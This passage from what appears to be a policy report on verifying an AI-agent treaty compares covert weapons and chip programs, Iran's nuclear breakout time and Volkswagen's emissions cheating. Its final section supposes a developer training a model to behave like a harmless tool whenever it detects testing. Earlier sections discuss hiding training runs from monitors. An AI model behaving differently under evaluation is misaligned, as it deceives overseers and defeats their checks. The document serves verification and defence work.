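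It is hard to say how much of this secrecy caused. The American program also achieved little, which Eden's summary attributes to poor coordination, repeated reorganizations and low priority. The five programs differed in money, politics and skill, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. Eden also points out that the Soviet program produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite its inefficiencies, which suggests that secrecy harmed invention more than production. Once someone had a working recipe, people who did not know its purpose could follow it, as the calutron operators did.

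### Secret outside, open inside

Some secret projects have been very fast. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb 27 months later, in July 1945. Lockheed first flew the U-2 spy plane about eight months after President Eisenhower approved it in November 1954. A small group designed the plane, working next to the people who built it. Both projects had ample money, political backing and staff who could talk to one another but not to outsiders.

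These are famous successes, and people are less likely to write memoirs about secret projects that failed. Even so, if a covert project is small enough to brief everyone, a verifier shouldn't count on secrecy to slow it much. But every member of the team would then know enough to expose the whole project.

### When the papers stopped

Secrecy can itself attract attention. In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had just helped discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own, and published a note about it in an American journal. In early 1942, as an air force lieutenant, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing else on fission by the leading researchers. He concluded that the Americans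 were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

Flerov was right, though his letter may not have changed much. Soviet spies in Britain had already obtained a report on how to build a bomb, and the Soviet government restarted uranium research that September in response to several warnings. The case is useful because the censorship had kept secrets out of the journals, but Flerov knew the field well enough to notice what was missing.

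Gross's patent study shows the same kind of success. Technical words from the titles of secret patents became distinctly more common in other patents and in books only in 1945, as the secrecy orders ended. But a foreign reader would not have noticed the absence of a word that had never been in print. Flerov could spot the gap in publications on fission because it had been a popular subject until 1940.

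Silence from a leading AI company is weak evidence of a covert project, because these companies already withhold many technical details. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its hardware and how the company had trained it, and competitors have since disclosed similarly little. Suppose that 1 laboratory in 50 has a covert project, and that 90 percent of those with one publish nothing on the subject. If only 5 percent of the other laboratories were silent, a silent laboratory would have about a 27 percent chance of having a covert project. If 80 percent of them were silent, the chance would be about 2 percent, almost the same as for a laboratory picked at random.

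A change in publishing habits is more informative than silence alone. Alibaba, Xiaomi and Meituan have all published detailed accounts of how they trained their models. If one of them stopped, a verifier would have reason to ask why, although the most likely reason would be that it no longer wanted to help competitors. It would be more suspicious if several specialists in training agents, at different universities, stopped publishing in the same few months without announcing new jobs. A careful project would have its recruits keep publishing harmless work, as the Soviet anti-plague scientists did.

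Scher suggests requiring laboratories to register their research plans in advance. Silence would then become informative again, because leaving a plan out of the register would break a rule whatever the reason. But laboratories would write their own entries, so one could avoid a gap in the register by filing a false entry.

### The machine in Shenzhen

A recent Chinese project to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine combined strict compartments with a good deal of public activity. EUV machines use light of a very short wavelength to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of these machines, which cost about $250 million each. It has never sold one to a customer in China because the Netherlands blocks the sales under American pressure.

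According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype lithography machine in early 2025. It could generate the right kind of light but had not made a working chip. The team was hiding the project from the governments that control exports and from the company whose designs it was copying. The project violated no treaty, because China had never agreed not to build such a machine.

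The team included former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases, and the managers told him to call them by those names. The cards were meant to hide the recruits' identities from other workers at the site. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the team was building or that its members were there.

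Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinated a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers. It kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Staff on semiconductor teams often slept at work and could not go home during the week, and those on more sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones. About 100 recent graduates took apart components from lithography machines and tried to reassemble them. A camera filmed each desk, and graduates who succeeded earned a bonus.

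This last job is easy to divide, since a graduate can rebuild a part without knowing where the whole machine is. But Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. They had built their skill over years of working together in an ordinary company, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks secret programs struggle to create that kind of knowledge. China recruited people who already had it. However, ASML isn't completely open internally, since it lets only selected employees see its EUV knowledge.

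It is unclear whether the compartments slowed the work. Reuters' sources blamed export restrictions and the difficulty of obtaining precise optics like those of the German company Zeiss. Asia Times (2025) cites Chinese media reports of two teams developing EUV light sources in parallel. Separate teams might have repeated each other's mistakes, but trying two approaches at once can also save time, and the Manhattan Project enriched uranium by several methods. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial production. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Those dates are three to five years after the prototype, but working chips are an easier goal than a commercial product, and the Chinese team knew from the start that the method worked.

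### How it became known

Two people with knowledge of the lithography project described the prototype to Reuters, and others confirmed parts of the story. The two could describe the laboratory, the optics, the purchasing and the graduates' desks, so separating the teams had not limited their knowledge to one subject. Someone has to combine the parts of a divided project, and that person knows enough to reveal most of it.

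Some of the supporting evidence was already public. Government policy documents offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at three to five million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). One institute involved advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. A group under Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Auctions in China sold older ASML equipment as late as October 2025, and two current ASML employees said that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. This evidence didn't reveal the prototype, but it showed that people were hiring, inventing and buying for the same purpose, and a project that needs new staff can't easily stop advertising.

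The account of the prototype still rests on anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government responded to Reuters' questions. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quotes a China watcher who suggested that the Dutch authorities had allowed a "massive security failure". Reuters noted that European privacy law makes it hard for ASML to track former employees.

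By the autumn of 2026, Chinese companies were talking openly about the technology. Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). A week later, Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, had publicly shown a light source. It was three to five years from mass production and produced 15 watts, while ASML's commercial machines have used sources of 250 watts or more. Yu's statement supports the claim that a national effort exists, but not the details about aliases and separated teams. It is also unclear whether the start-up is connected to the Shenzhen laboratory.

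China's public claims may be as misleading as its earlier silence. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes China as promoting a breakthrough that still leaves it far behind ASML. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen prototype had still made no chips in August. A government has a reason to exaggerate its progress if it wants export controls to look futile, and to play it down if it fears tighter controls.

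China has made more progress with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that prints coarser circuits. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that production of an advanced version had begun. James puts the output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, citing the Financial Times, adds that the leading Chinese model uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. Such a lens is better evidence for an investigator than a general-purpose part, because it has only one lawful buyer. Its presence anywhere else needs explaining, and it could have come from few places.

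### Which AI work divides well

Some jobs in training an agent can be done by people who don't know what they are building, as the calutron operators didn't, while others require people who do, as designing the bomb did. The table is a rough judgment based on the training methods that Alibaba and other developers have published.

| Work | Could the staff stay ignorant of the purpose? | What would probably suffer |
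|---|---|---|
| Keeping the chips running | Yes | Very little |
| Writing practice tasks | Mostly | Some tasks would not suit the goal |
| Training a specialist model in one field | Partly | Teams would repeat work and make models that combine badly |
| Reading transcripts and correcting the scoring | Hardly | Cheating by the model would go unnoticed |
| Combining the specialists and testing the result | No | The work could not be done |

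Transcripts are the hardest part of the work to divide among compartments. When Alibaba's coding model began downloading the real bug fixes, the team had to recognize this as cheating before they could stop it. An engineer who knew only that the score should go up would have reported good progress. Oak Ridge had the same problem when staff followed rules whose purpose nobody had explained to them.

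Training specialist models separately would give a covert project natural compartments. Moonshot trained nine models before combining them, and most of the people working on a coding specialist wouldn't need to know about one that handles bank accounts. But the group that combined the models would know about all of them. The signed staff statements that Scher suggests would fail if the signers came from separate compartments, because they could all sign honestly. Statements from the people who combine the models and read the transcripts would be worth more. An inspector could also ask ordinary staff what they think their work is for. If people who work on the same model give different answers, or say they are not allowed to ask, that needs an explanation.

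Compartments matter less in a small project. A handful of engineers could probably manage a 64-chip run like Surge AI's. They could all know the whole plan, so secrecy between them wouldn't slow the work.

### If AI agents do the research

AI agents could let a much bigger project work the same way. If agents wrote the training tasks, ran the experiments and read the transcripts, a few people could direct work that once needed hundreds. Feynman's operators worked harder once they knew they were helping to fight a war. An agent may not need that encouragement, but if its instructions leave out what a model is for, it may miss the same faults that an uninformed engineer would.

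However, the developer would have less reason to leave anything out. An agent doesn't go home, meet former colleagues or seek asylum. The project could give every agent the full plan while telling very few people, and so allow open discussion, as Los Alamos did, with less risk of a spy like Fuchs. If that worked, verifiers would no longer benefit from the delays that compartments cause or from the large number of people who might talk.

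They might gain some written evidence in return. Agents usually leave a record of their instructions, commands and results, and a developer needs at least part of it to find mistakes. If every agent has the full plan, a single transcript could expose the whole project, as no dial reading at Oak Ridge could have. The developer could delete the records, but a rule requiring hashes of them would reveal the deletions on any declared system. An agent might also refuse the work or report it, depending on how its maker trained it, though a developer with its own copy of the model could try to train that behavior away. If the agents ran on another company's service, that company could read the requests.

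People would still have to buy the chips, repair them and decide what to build. Researchers could test how much secrecy would harm the rest of the work. They could give two groups of agents the same research problems, explain the purpose to only one group, and compare the results. Feynman had no second group of operators to compare with his own, but researchers could easily create one by running more copies of a model.

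## Iran's nuclear program and the strategy of stopping just short

A developer can avoid most of the difficulties of secrecy by doing nearly all of its work openly and leaving out only the forbidden last step. This is called latency, which means having the lawful means to build a forbidden thing quickly without building it. Breakout time is the time between deciding to break a limit and having the forbidden capability. If it is short, the project has to stay secret for only a few days or weeks, which gives insiders little time to come forward. By comparison, it took 16 years for the first major defector to emerge from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program.

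Iran is the best-documented case of latency, a concept that is imprecise even for nuclear weapons. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) defines it as a country's underlying capacity to build such weapons, and acknowledges that analysts disagree on what should count as latency.

### The weapons work stopped and the enrichment continued

A uranium bomb needs highly enriched uranium and a device that makes it explode. Iran once worked on both. In its final assessment, the IAEA (2015) described a structured program of weapons-related work before the end of 2003. Some activities continued later, but the IAEA judged that none of the work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills.

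The agency reported in 2011 that Iran had abruptly halted the program, known as the AMAD Plan, in late 2003. The staff stayed long enough to write up their results, then cleaned or disposed of equipment that might have revealed their work. Their leader, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, later ran a series of defense research bodies. According to the US Treasury, one of these still employed many former AMAD researchers in 2019. Iran no longer had an organized bomb program, but it still had the records and many of the people.

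Enrichment was different because it has lawful uses. Power reactors use uranium containing less than 5 percent of the isotope uranium-235, some research reactors use 20 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to any of these levels. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows peaceful nuclear work if inspectors can check the material, but Iran did not always let them. It kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an opposition group revealed it in 2002.

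The IAEA concentrates on material because, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium is also easier to track than knowledge because it is radioactive and fairly rare.

### Why 60 percent is close to 90

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium depends on the capacity of the centrifuges, the amount of uranium they start with, and how enriched it already is. The agreement limited all three by allowing Iran to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, keep up to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride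 gas enriched to that level, and run up to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at Natanz. American officials said that under these limits Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. It takes about 5,000 units to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, and a first-generation centrifuge performs about 0.9 units a year:

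5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years.

The permitted stock of gas would have saved Iran some of this work, while rearranging the centrifuges would have taken extra time.

The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60 percent by 2021. Reaching 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, because nearly all the uranium-238 has been removed by then. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That ratio falls to two-thirds of an atom at 60 percent and one-ninth at 90 percent. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from a large stock of 60 percent material takes only about 60 units of work, which the same 5,060 centrifuges could do in five days.

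The US Defense Intelligence Agency similarly estimated in May 2025 that Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to Legis1, which follows the US Congress. By June, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form as roughly enough for a weapon, so the stock could have supplied about ten weapons (440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6).

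### From material to a usable weapon

To make a bomb from weapons-grade uranium, engineers have to turn the uranium from gas into metal, shape it, and surround it with explosives that compress it evenly. American estimates of the time to a weapon include these steps as well as enrichment, according to an earlier version of the Congressional Research Service brief. The resulting device would be suitable for a test explosion but might not fit on a missile.

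| Period | Time to material for one bomb | Time to a usable weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 2015 agreement | About a year | More than a year |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | Less than a week | Three to six months |
| Latest estimates, 2026 | Weeks, if Iran can recover its uranium and has a working plant | Nine months to a year |

News reports often confuse the two columns. Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026), based on a Reuters report, describes the three to six months as the time to produce material. That would contradict the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of less than a week, so the figure almost certainly covers building the weapon too.

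Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and began a broader campaign in February 2026. In May 2026, American intelligence agencies still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a weapon, the same as after the first strikes. The bombing had destroyed centrifuges, but Iran still had the highly enriched uranium it had spent years producing, and Israel National News reports that experts attributed the unchanged estimate to that stock. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* states that, with further enrichment, the stock could yield material for nine or ten weapons within weeks. But FDD's *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, from a think tank that favors dismantling the whole program, says Iran has no operating enrichment plants.

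Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and nobody has inspected the plant since. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. As Stephen N R wrote that month in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, there was no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move toward a bomb. But inspectors could not check the location or condition of the uranium.

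Before the strikes, American and IAEA officials said they were confident they could detect a breakout, even at a secret site. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in late June 2025. In November 2026 it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The attacks lengthened the time Iran would need for a breakout but also made it harder to know whether one had started.

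Stopping short of a bomb did not keep Iran safe. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* finds that Iran's ability to build one failed to deter major attacks, and that between 2023 and 2025 Iran became less secure as its capability grew. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* argues that the pace and targets of the June 2025 attacks do not suggest that Iran was about to build a weapon. Rivals may act against a country for being able to build a bomb, without waiting for it to start building one. A company that could quickly build a forbidden agent would not be bombed, so it has less reason than a country to keep its distance from the limit.

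### The calculation for an AI agent

A developer that sells only AI tools can still hold most of what an agent needs: a permitted model, software that lets the model use tools, a set of training tasks and a team that knows how to use them. The model resembles uranium enriched to 60 percent, because most of the work has already gone into it. The last stage is to train the model on the tasks and let it act without review. Until the developer starts that stage, a verifier may have no violation to find.

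In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, with a cap of 10²³ FLOP. They chose to limit changes to existing models because many are already public and nobody could stop people from using them. The time to reach the cap is

breakout time = remaining FLOP ÷ effective FLOP per second.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With 1,000 of them, the calculation is

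10²³ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

The table also includes a run of 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the size of Surge AI's coding run.

| H100s | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 2 days |
| 64 | 6 weeks | 11 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |

The shortest times are theoretical, because such a small run could not make full use of thousands of chips. But a 1,000-chip cluster, which satellite analysts would probably miss, could reach the treaty's cap over a long weekend.

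The times in the table depend heavily on the assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a faster, less precise number format at 50 percent of peak speed. At that rate, 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days instead of six months. Reinforcement learning could be much slower, because chips often run far below their peak speed while a model generates its attempts. At 10 percent of peak, every time in the table would be four times as long.

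The number of operations remaining is even less certain. The treaty's cap applies to all post-training, whether or not it produces an agent, and Surge AI's coding run needed only about a hundredth of that amount. The training needed to make a tool into a competent general agent depends on the tool. A coding model that can already do the work may need no more training, and the breakout time is then however long it takes to give the model new permissions and switch off the approval step. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a related limit on using training computation as a warning sign, which is that letting a model do more computation while it answers can give it new abilities without a new training run.

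### Tasks, failed runs and testing

The formula gives something like the time to material, not the time to a usable weapon. A developer also has to write the tasks, repeat runs that fail and test the result. Suppose a developer with 1,000 H100s needs four runs of 10²³ FLOP before one works, followed by a month of testing:

4 × 2.9 days + 30 days ≈ 42 days.

With half as many chips, the total would rise only to 53 days, because testing takes most of the time. With 16 chips, it would be about two years. Taking chips away from a well-equipped developer therefore causes little delay unless the verifier takes nearly all of them.

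Writing the tasks might take longer than everything else, but a developer could do it in advance, just as Iran did its design studies years before it had the uranium. This is legal if the rule covers only training and use. The developer could also learn from training a lawful coding assistant, which runs into many of the same problems. A verifier estimating a developer's breakout time should therefore ask about its tasks and past experiments as well as count its chips.

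Agents also differ from bombs in ways that favor the developer. Iran needs separate material for every bomb, but a developer that has trained one agent can copy it. Inspectors could once measure Iran's stock of uranium to within a fraction of a kilogram, but no one can measure how many copies of a model exist. Bombing or seizing a data center might not eliminate the model, because one the size of Alibaba's fits on a portable drive, and its owner could resume training wherever there were chips.

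### Fewer chips or weaker models

One remedy is to limit how many chips a developer may hold. To guarantee 30 days before a run reaches 10²³ FLOP, the limit would have to be

10²³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 million seconds) ≈ 96 H100s.

A company that serves millions of customers needs far more than that. For a run of 10²¹ FLOP, the limit would be a single chip. Better algorithms would also shorten the warning. If they kept cutting the computation needed by two-thirds every year, a limit that gave 30 days of warning would give only ten after a year.

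Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. A state might then need a decade or more to replace them, and the construction would be conspicuous. They decided against it because it would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI, and because they think verifiers can track chips and check their use. Their draft treaty would instead let its governing council cap yearly chip production, so that no member could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

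Regulators could also limit the capability of the permitted model, as the 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium. A weaker model would need more training to become a useful agent. Iran shipped most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia under the agreement, but no government can remove every copy of a public model. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released many of them. Keeping the strongest tools on monitored servers would help only insofar as they were better than the ones anyone could download.

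### Monitoring and agreed warning time

Monitoring does not lengthen breakout time, but it can help a verifier notice a violation sooner. The verifier must then confirm the violation and act on it before the developer finishes. Monthly inspections would be useless against a three-day run. Under the draft treaty, declared sites might have to be within, for example, 12 hours of an international airport. Inspectors who set out when a run began on 10,000 H100s could arrive five hours after it reached 10²³ FLOP.

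The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring at every declared cluster. If the available methods cannot show that the chips are doing permitted work, the owner must switch them off and inspectors must verify that they stay off. Chips that a verifier could disable remotely would allow a quicker response, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop.

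The host can also end the monitoring. In February 2021, Iran stopped the extra checks required by the 2015 agreement, years before it stopped cooperating altogether. An AI agreement could treat a loss of monitoring as the possible start of a breakout. For a site with 1,000 H100s, the other parties would then have three days to restore monitoring or respond. That is too short for most diplomacy, so they would need to agree on the response beforehand.

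Another remedy is an agreed warning time. The parties decide how long they need to respond to a breakout, then set chip limits, model limits and monitoring requirements that give them that much time. The 2015 agreement with Iran took the same approach, with a target of one year. For agents, the parties might also require 60 days' notice before anyone trains a permitted model on agent tasks. Training without notice would then be a violation as soon as it began, so inspectors would have to detect the run but would not have to prove that the finished system was an agent.

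Daley examines a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and monitor them, but both could keep developing AI. This might appeal to governments that reject a cap but fear being surprised. It would appeal much less to a government that expected a lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage, because warning would help its rival catch up. Daley also insists that the warning come early, and calls detection "information, not a warning" if it happens only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

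Technical calculations cannot determine how much warning is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Negotiations over AI could stall in the same way. A government that wants more certainty will ask for more data on chip use, but a rival will want to provide less because the data might also reveal how its laboratories work.

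### Honest preparation

Most developers that could build an agent quickly will not be planning to break the rule. A company that makes coding assistants already needs, for its lawful product, most of what it would need to build an agent. A government laboratory might keep the means to build agents in case a rival cheats, and a company might prepare for a license it expects to receive. Banning everything that shortens breakout time would also ban many of the tools that the rule is supposed to allow.

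Nuclear rules have the same problem. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Europe, and has the industry to build weapons. Few governments treat it as a violator. IAEA inspectors verify what material is in Japan and what the country does with it, not whether it could build a bomb. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest version of these inspections, which covers undeclared sites as well as declared ones. An earlier version, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones.

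Regulators can still restrict preparations that lawful work doesn't need. Iran's power reactor did not need uranium enriched to 60 percent, so the stock was suspicious even though Iran declared it. But a government or developer can usually think of a lawful purpose. In November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to Iran's supreme leader, suggested that Iran might enrich to 90 percent for nuclear propulsion. A coding company with thousands of banking tasks might likewise say, perhaps truthfully, that it was testing its product's security.

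A more workable rule would let developers keep these capabilities but require them to declare their chips, models and task collections, so that a verifier could estimate how quickly each developer could build an agent. The verifier would most closely monitor those that could build one soonest. It would not need to judge their intentions, which can change with a new chief executive or a new government. But if a permitted coding model needs only a change of settings to work as an agent, even continuous monitoring will give almost no warning. Regulators would then have to either restrict a model that people use as a tool or accept that its owner could break the rule before anyone could respond.

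## Volkswagen's emissions software and the deceived regulator

A regulator learns little from testing a product if the maker can change how it behaves with a setting. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that fully cleaned the exhaust only when it detected an official emissions test. The company hid no buildings or purchases. It submitted the cars for approval, and they passed. Volkswagen admitted the deception in a statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017.

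### How the cars recognized the test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify a car model before anyone can sell it. In the main test, the car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers in a laboratory, while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The limit for the Volkswagen diesels was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant, per kilometer. Manufacturers also had to describe every device that changes how the emission controls work, but Volkswagen left one out.

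In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a 2.0-liter diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realized that the engine could not both meet the stricter emissions limits due in 2007 and attract enough buyers. The engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that recognized the published speed schedules used in emissions tests. The software ran the car in a mode that met the limit during a test, then switched to one with much weaker emission controls on the road.

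Audi's engineers did something similar with a 3.0-liter engine, which cleaned its exhaust by injecting a urea solution. The software injected less urea on the road, so drivers could go longer between services and the car needed only a small urea tank, leaving more trunk space. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the 2.0-liter cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit and the 3.0-liter cars up to nine times.

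The software added almost nothing to the cost of each car, but around 2012 it began causing parts to fail in some customers' cars. The engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they had the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since it stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in older cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

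### Who knew

The statement of facts identifies six supervisors by letter, all below the company's management board. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was "pure" cheating on the test and that they could not use it in that form. Other engineers objected that autumn. In November the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand heard how the software worked, approved it, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. His successor also approved it after a heated meeting in October 2007.

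Engineers used a document to explain the 2012 failures to two more supervisors, and both told them to destroy it. Some employees objected to the steering-wheel check as well, but the head of engine development for the whole company authorized it in April 2013. By then, employees had raised concerns inside the company at least three times in seven years. None of them told American regulators about the software until August 2015.

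James Liang, an engineer who helped design the software, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016, according to the Department of Justice. In Germany, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison. The verdicts were not yet final. American prosecutors have also charged Martin Winterkorn, chief executive until September 2015, but have not won a conviction. His poor health had halted the German case against him, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*.

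### Three cars in California

The tests that exposed the software were meant to show that diesel cars could be cleaner, not to find fraud. Road tests in Europe had found diesels emitting several times the European limits, and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, wanted to show European legislators that cars sold under the stricter American rules emitted less. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the council hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000.

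In the spring of 2013, the team tested a rented Volkswagen Jetta, a rented BMW and a privately owned Volkswagen Passat. Each car carried a portable analyzer that sampled its exhaust as it drove. To check the analyzer, the team ran the Passat through the official test at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator. The analyzer measured 0.015 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer and CARB's instruments measured 0.018, so the analyzer was not overstating emissions.

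The table shows average emissions of nitrogen oxides as multiples of the legal limit. It is based on measurements from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), which did not name the cars.

| Where the car ran | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test, in the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Los Angeles highway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
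| Los Angeles city streets | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| San Diego city streets | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| San Francisco city streets | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The Los Angeles city route was almost the same as the one regulators had used decades earlier to design the official test. Both Volkswagens passed that test in the laboratory, but emitted about 20 times the limit on the streets the test was meant to represent. Traffic was slower than in the test, which might explain some of the difference. But the road tests began with warm engines, which should have made the cars cleaner.

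The team also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometers. Its emissions averaged six times the limit on the highway but met the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed. Researchers who had measured only those stretches would have found nothing wrong.

Thompson and colleagues suggested innocent reasons why the Passat was dirtier than the BMW, such as a catalyst that was too small or a setting that saved urea, and did not accuse anyone of cheating. A high reading could not show the cause. Even the BMW, which stayed close to the limit elsewhere, emitted ten times the limit on the mountain road.

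### Seventeen months of explanations

The West Virginia team presented its results in March 2014. Volkswagen's engineers formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions, and supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In April the task force showed one supervisor how large the fine for each car might be. In October employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the results. In December Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall. CARB kept testing the cars, and its questions became more specific.

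The regulators also had to approve Volkswagen's new models every year, and they threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 diesels. In August 2015, supervisors approved a script that would keep the software secret in a meeting with CARB. At the August 19 meeting, an employee ignored the script and revealed that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted using the software on September 3.

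Before that admission, a company lawyer had hinted to engineers that they should delete documents ahead of an order to preserve them. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands. Volkswagen later recovered many of them and reported the deletions to prosecutors.

For the larger 3.0-liter engines, changing the test worked much better than asking the company. On March 24, 2015, Audi employees told CARB that cars with these engines did not have the same problem, and CARB approved them the next day. On September 25, after Volkswagen's admission, EPA (2015) warned manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions drivers could expect in normal use. *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW)* (CARB, 2015) records that CARB began a similar screening program and applied it to the 3.0-liter cars. On November 2, EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating with those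 engines too. Volkswagen denied it that day, but Audi conceded the point on November 19.

Volkswagen was caught because outsiders measured its cars in ordinary use. Before 2015, regulators had tested even used cars on dynamometers, and no American rule required road tests of passenger cars. The company knew the test schedule and controlled the software and the explanations, but it did not control the rental agencies, the roads or the university's analyzer. This fits R. V. Jones's observation that deception fails when the observer has channels the deceiver does not control. However, the road measurements showed only that something was wrong. Volkswagen admitted the deception after regulators threatened to block sales and an employee departed from what the company had told staff to say.

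### The tested model and the running model

An AI developer could send an evaluator a restricted model and run a more capable one itself. It could also submit the model it uses, after training it to act like a tool whenever it seems to be under test. Volkswagen's fraud resembles the second method. The cars tested in the laboratory ran the same software as those on the road, so a check that the two were identical would have found nothing wrong. A verifier therefore needs to confirm that the tested system is the one in use and test it in conditions the system cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

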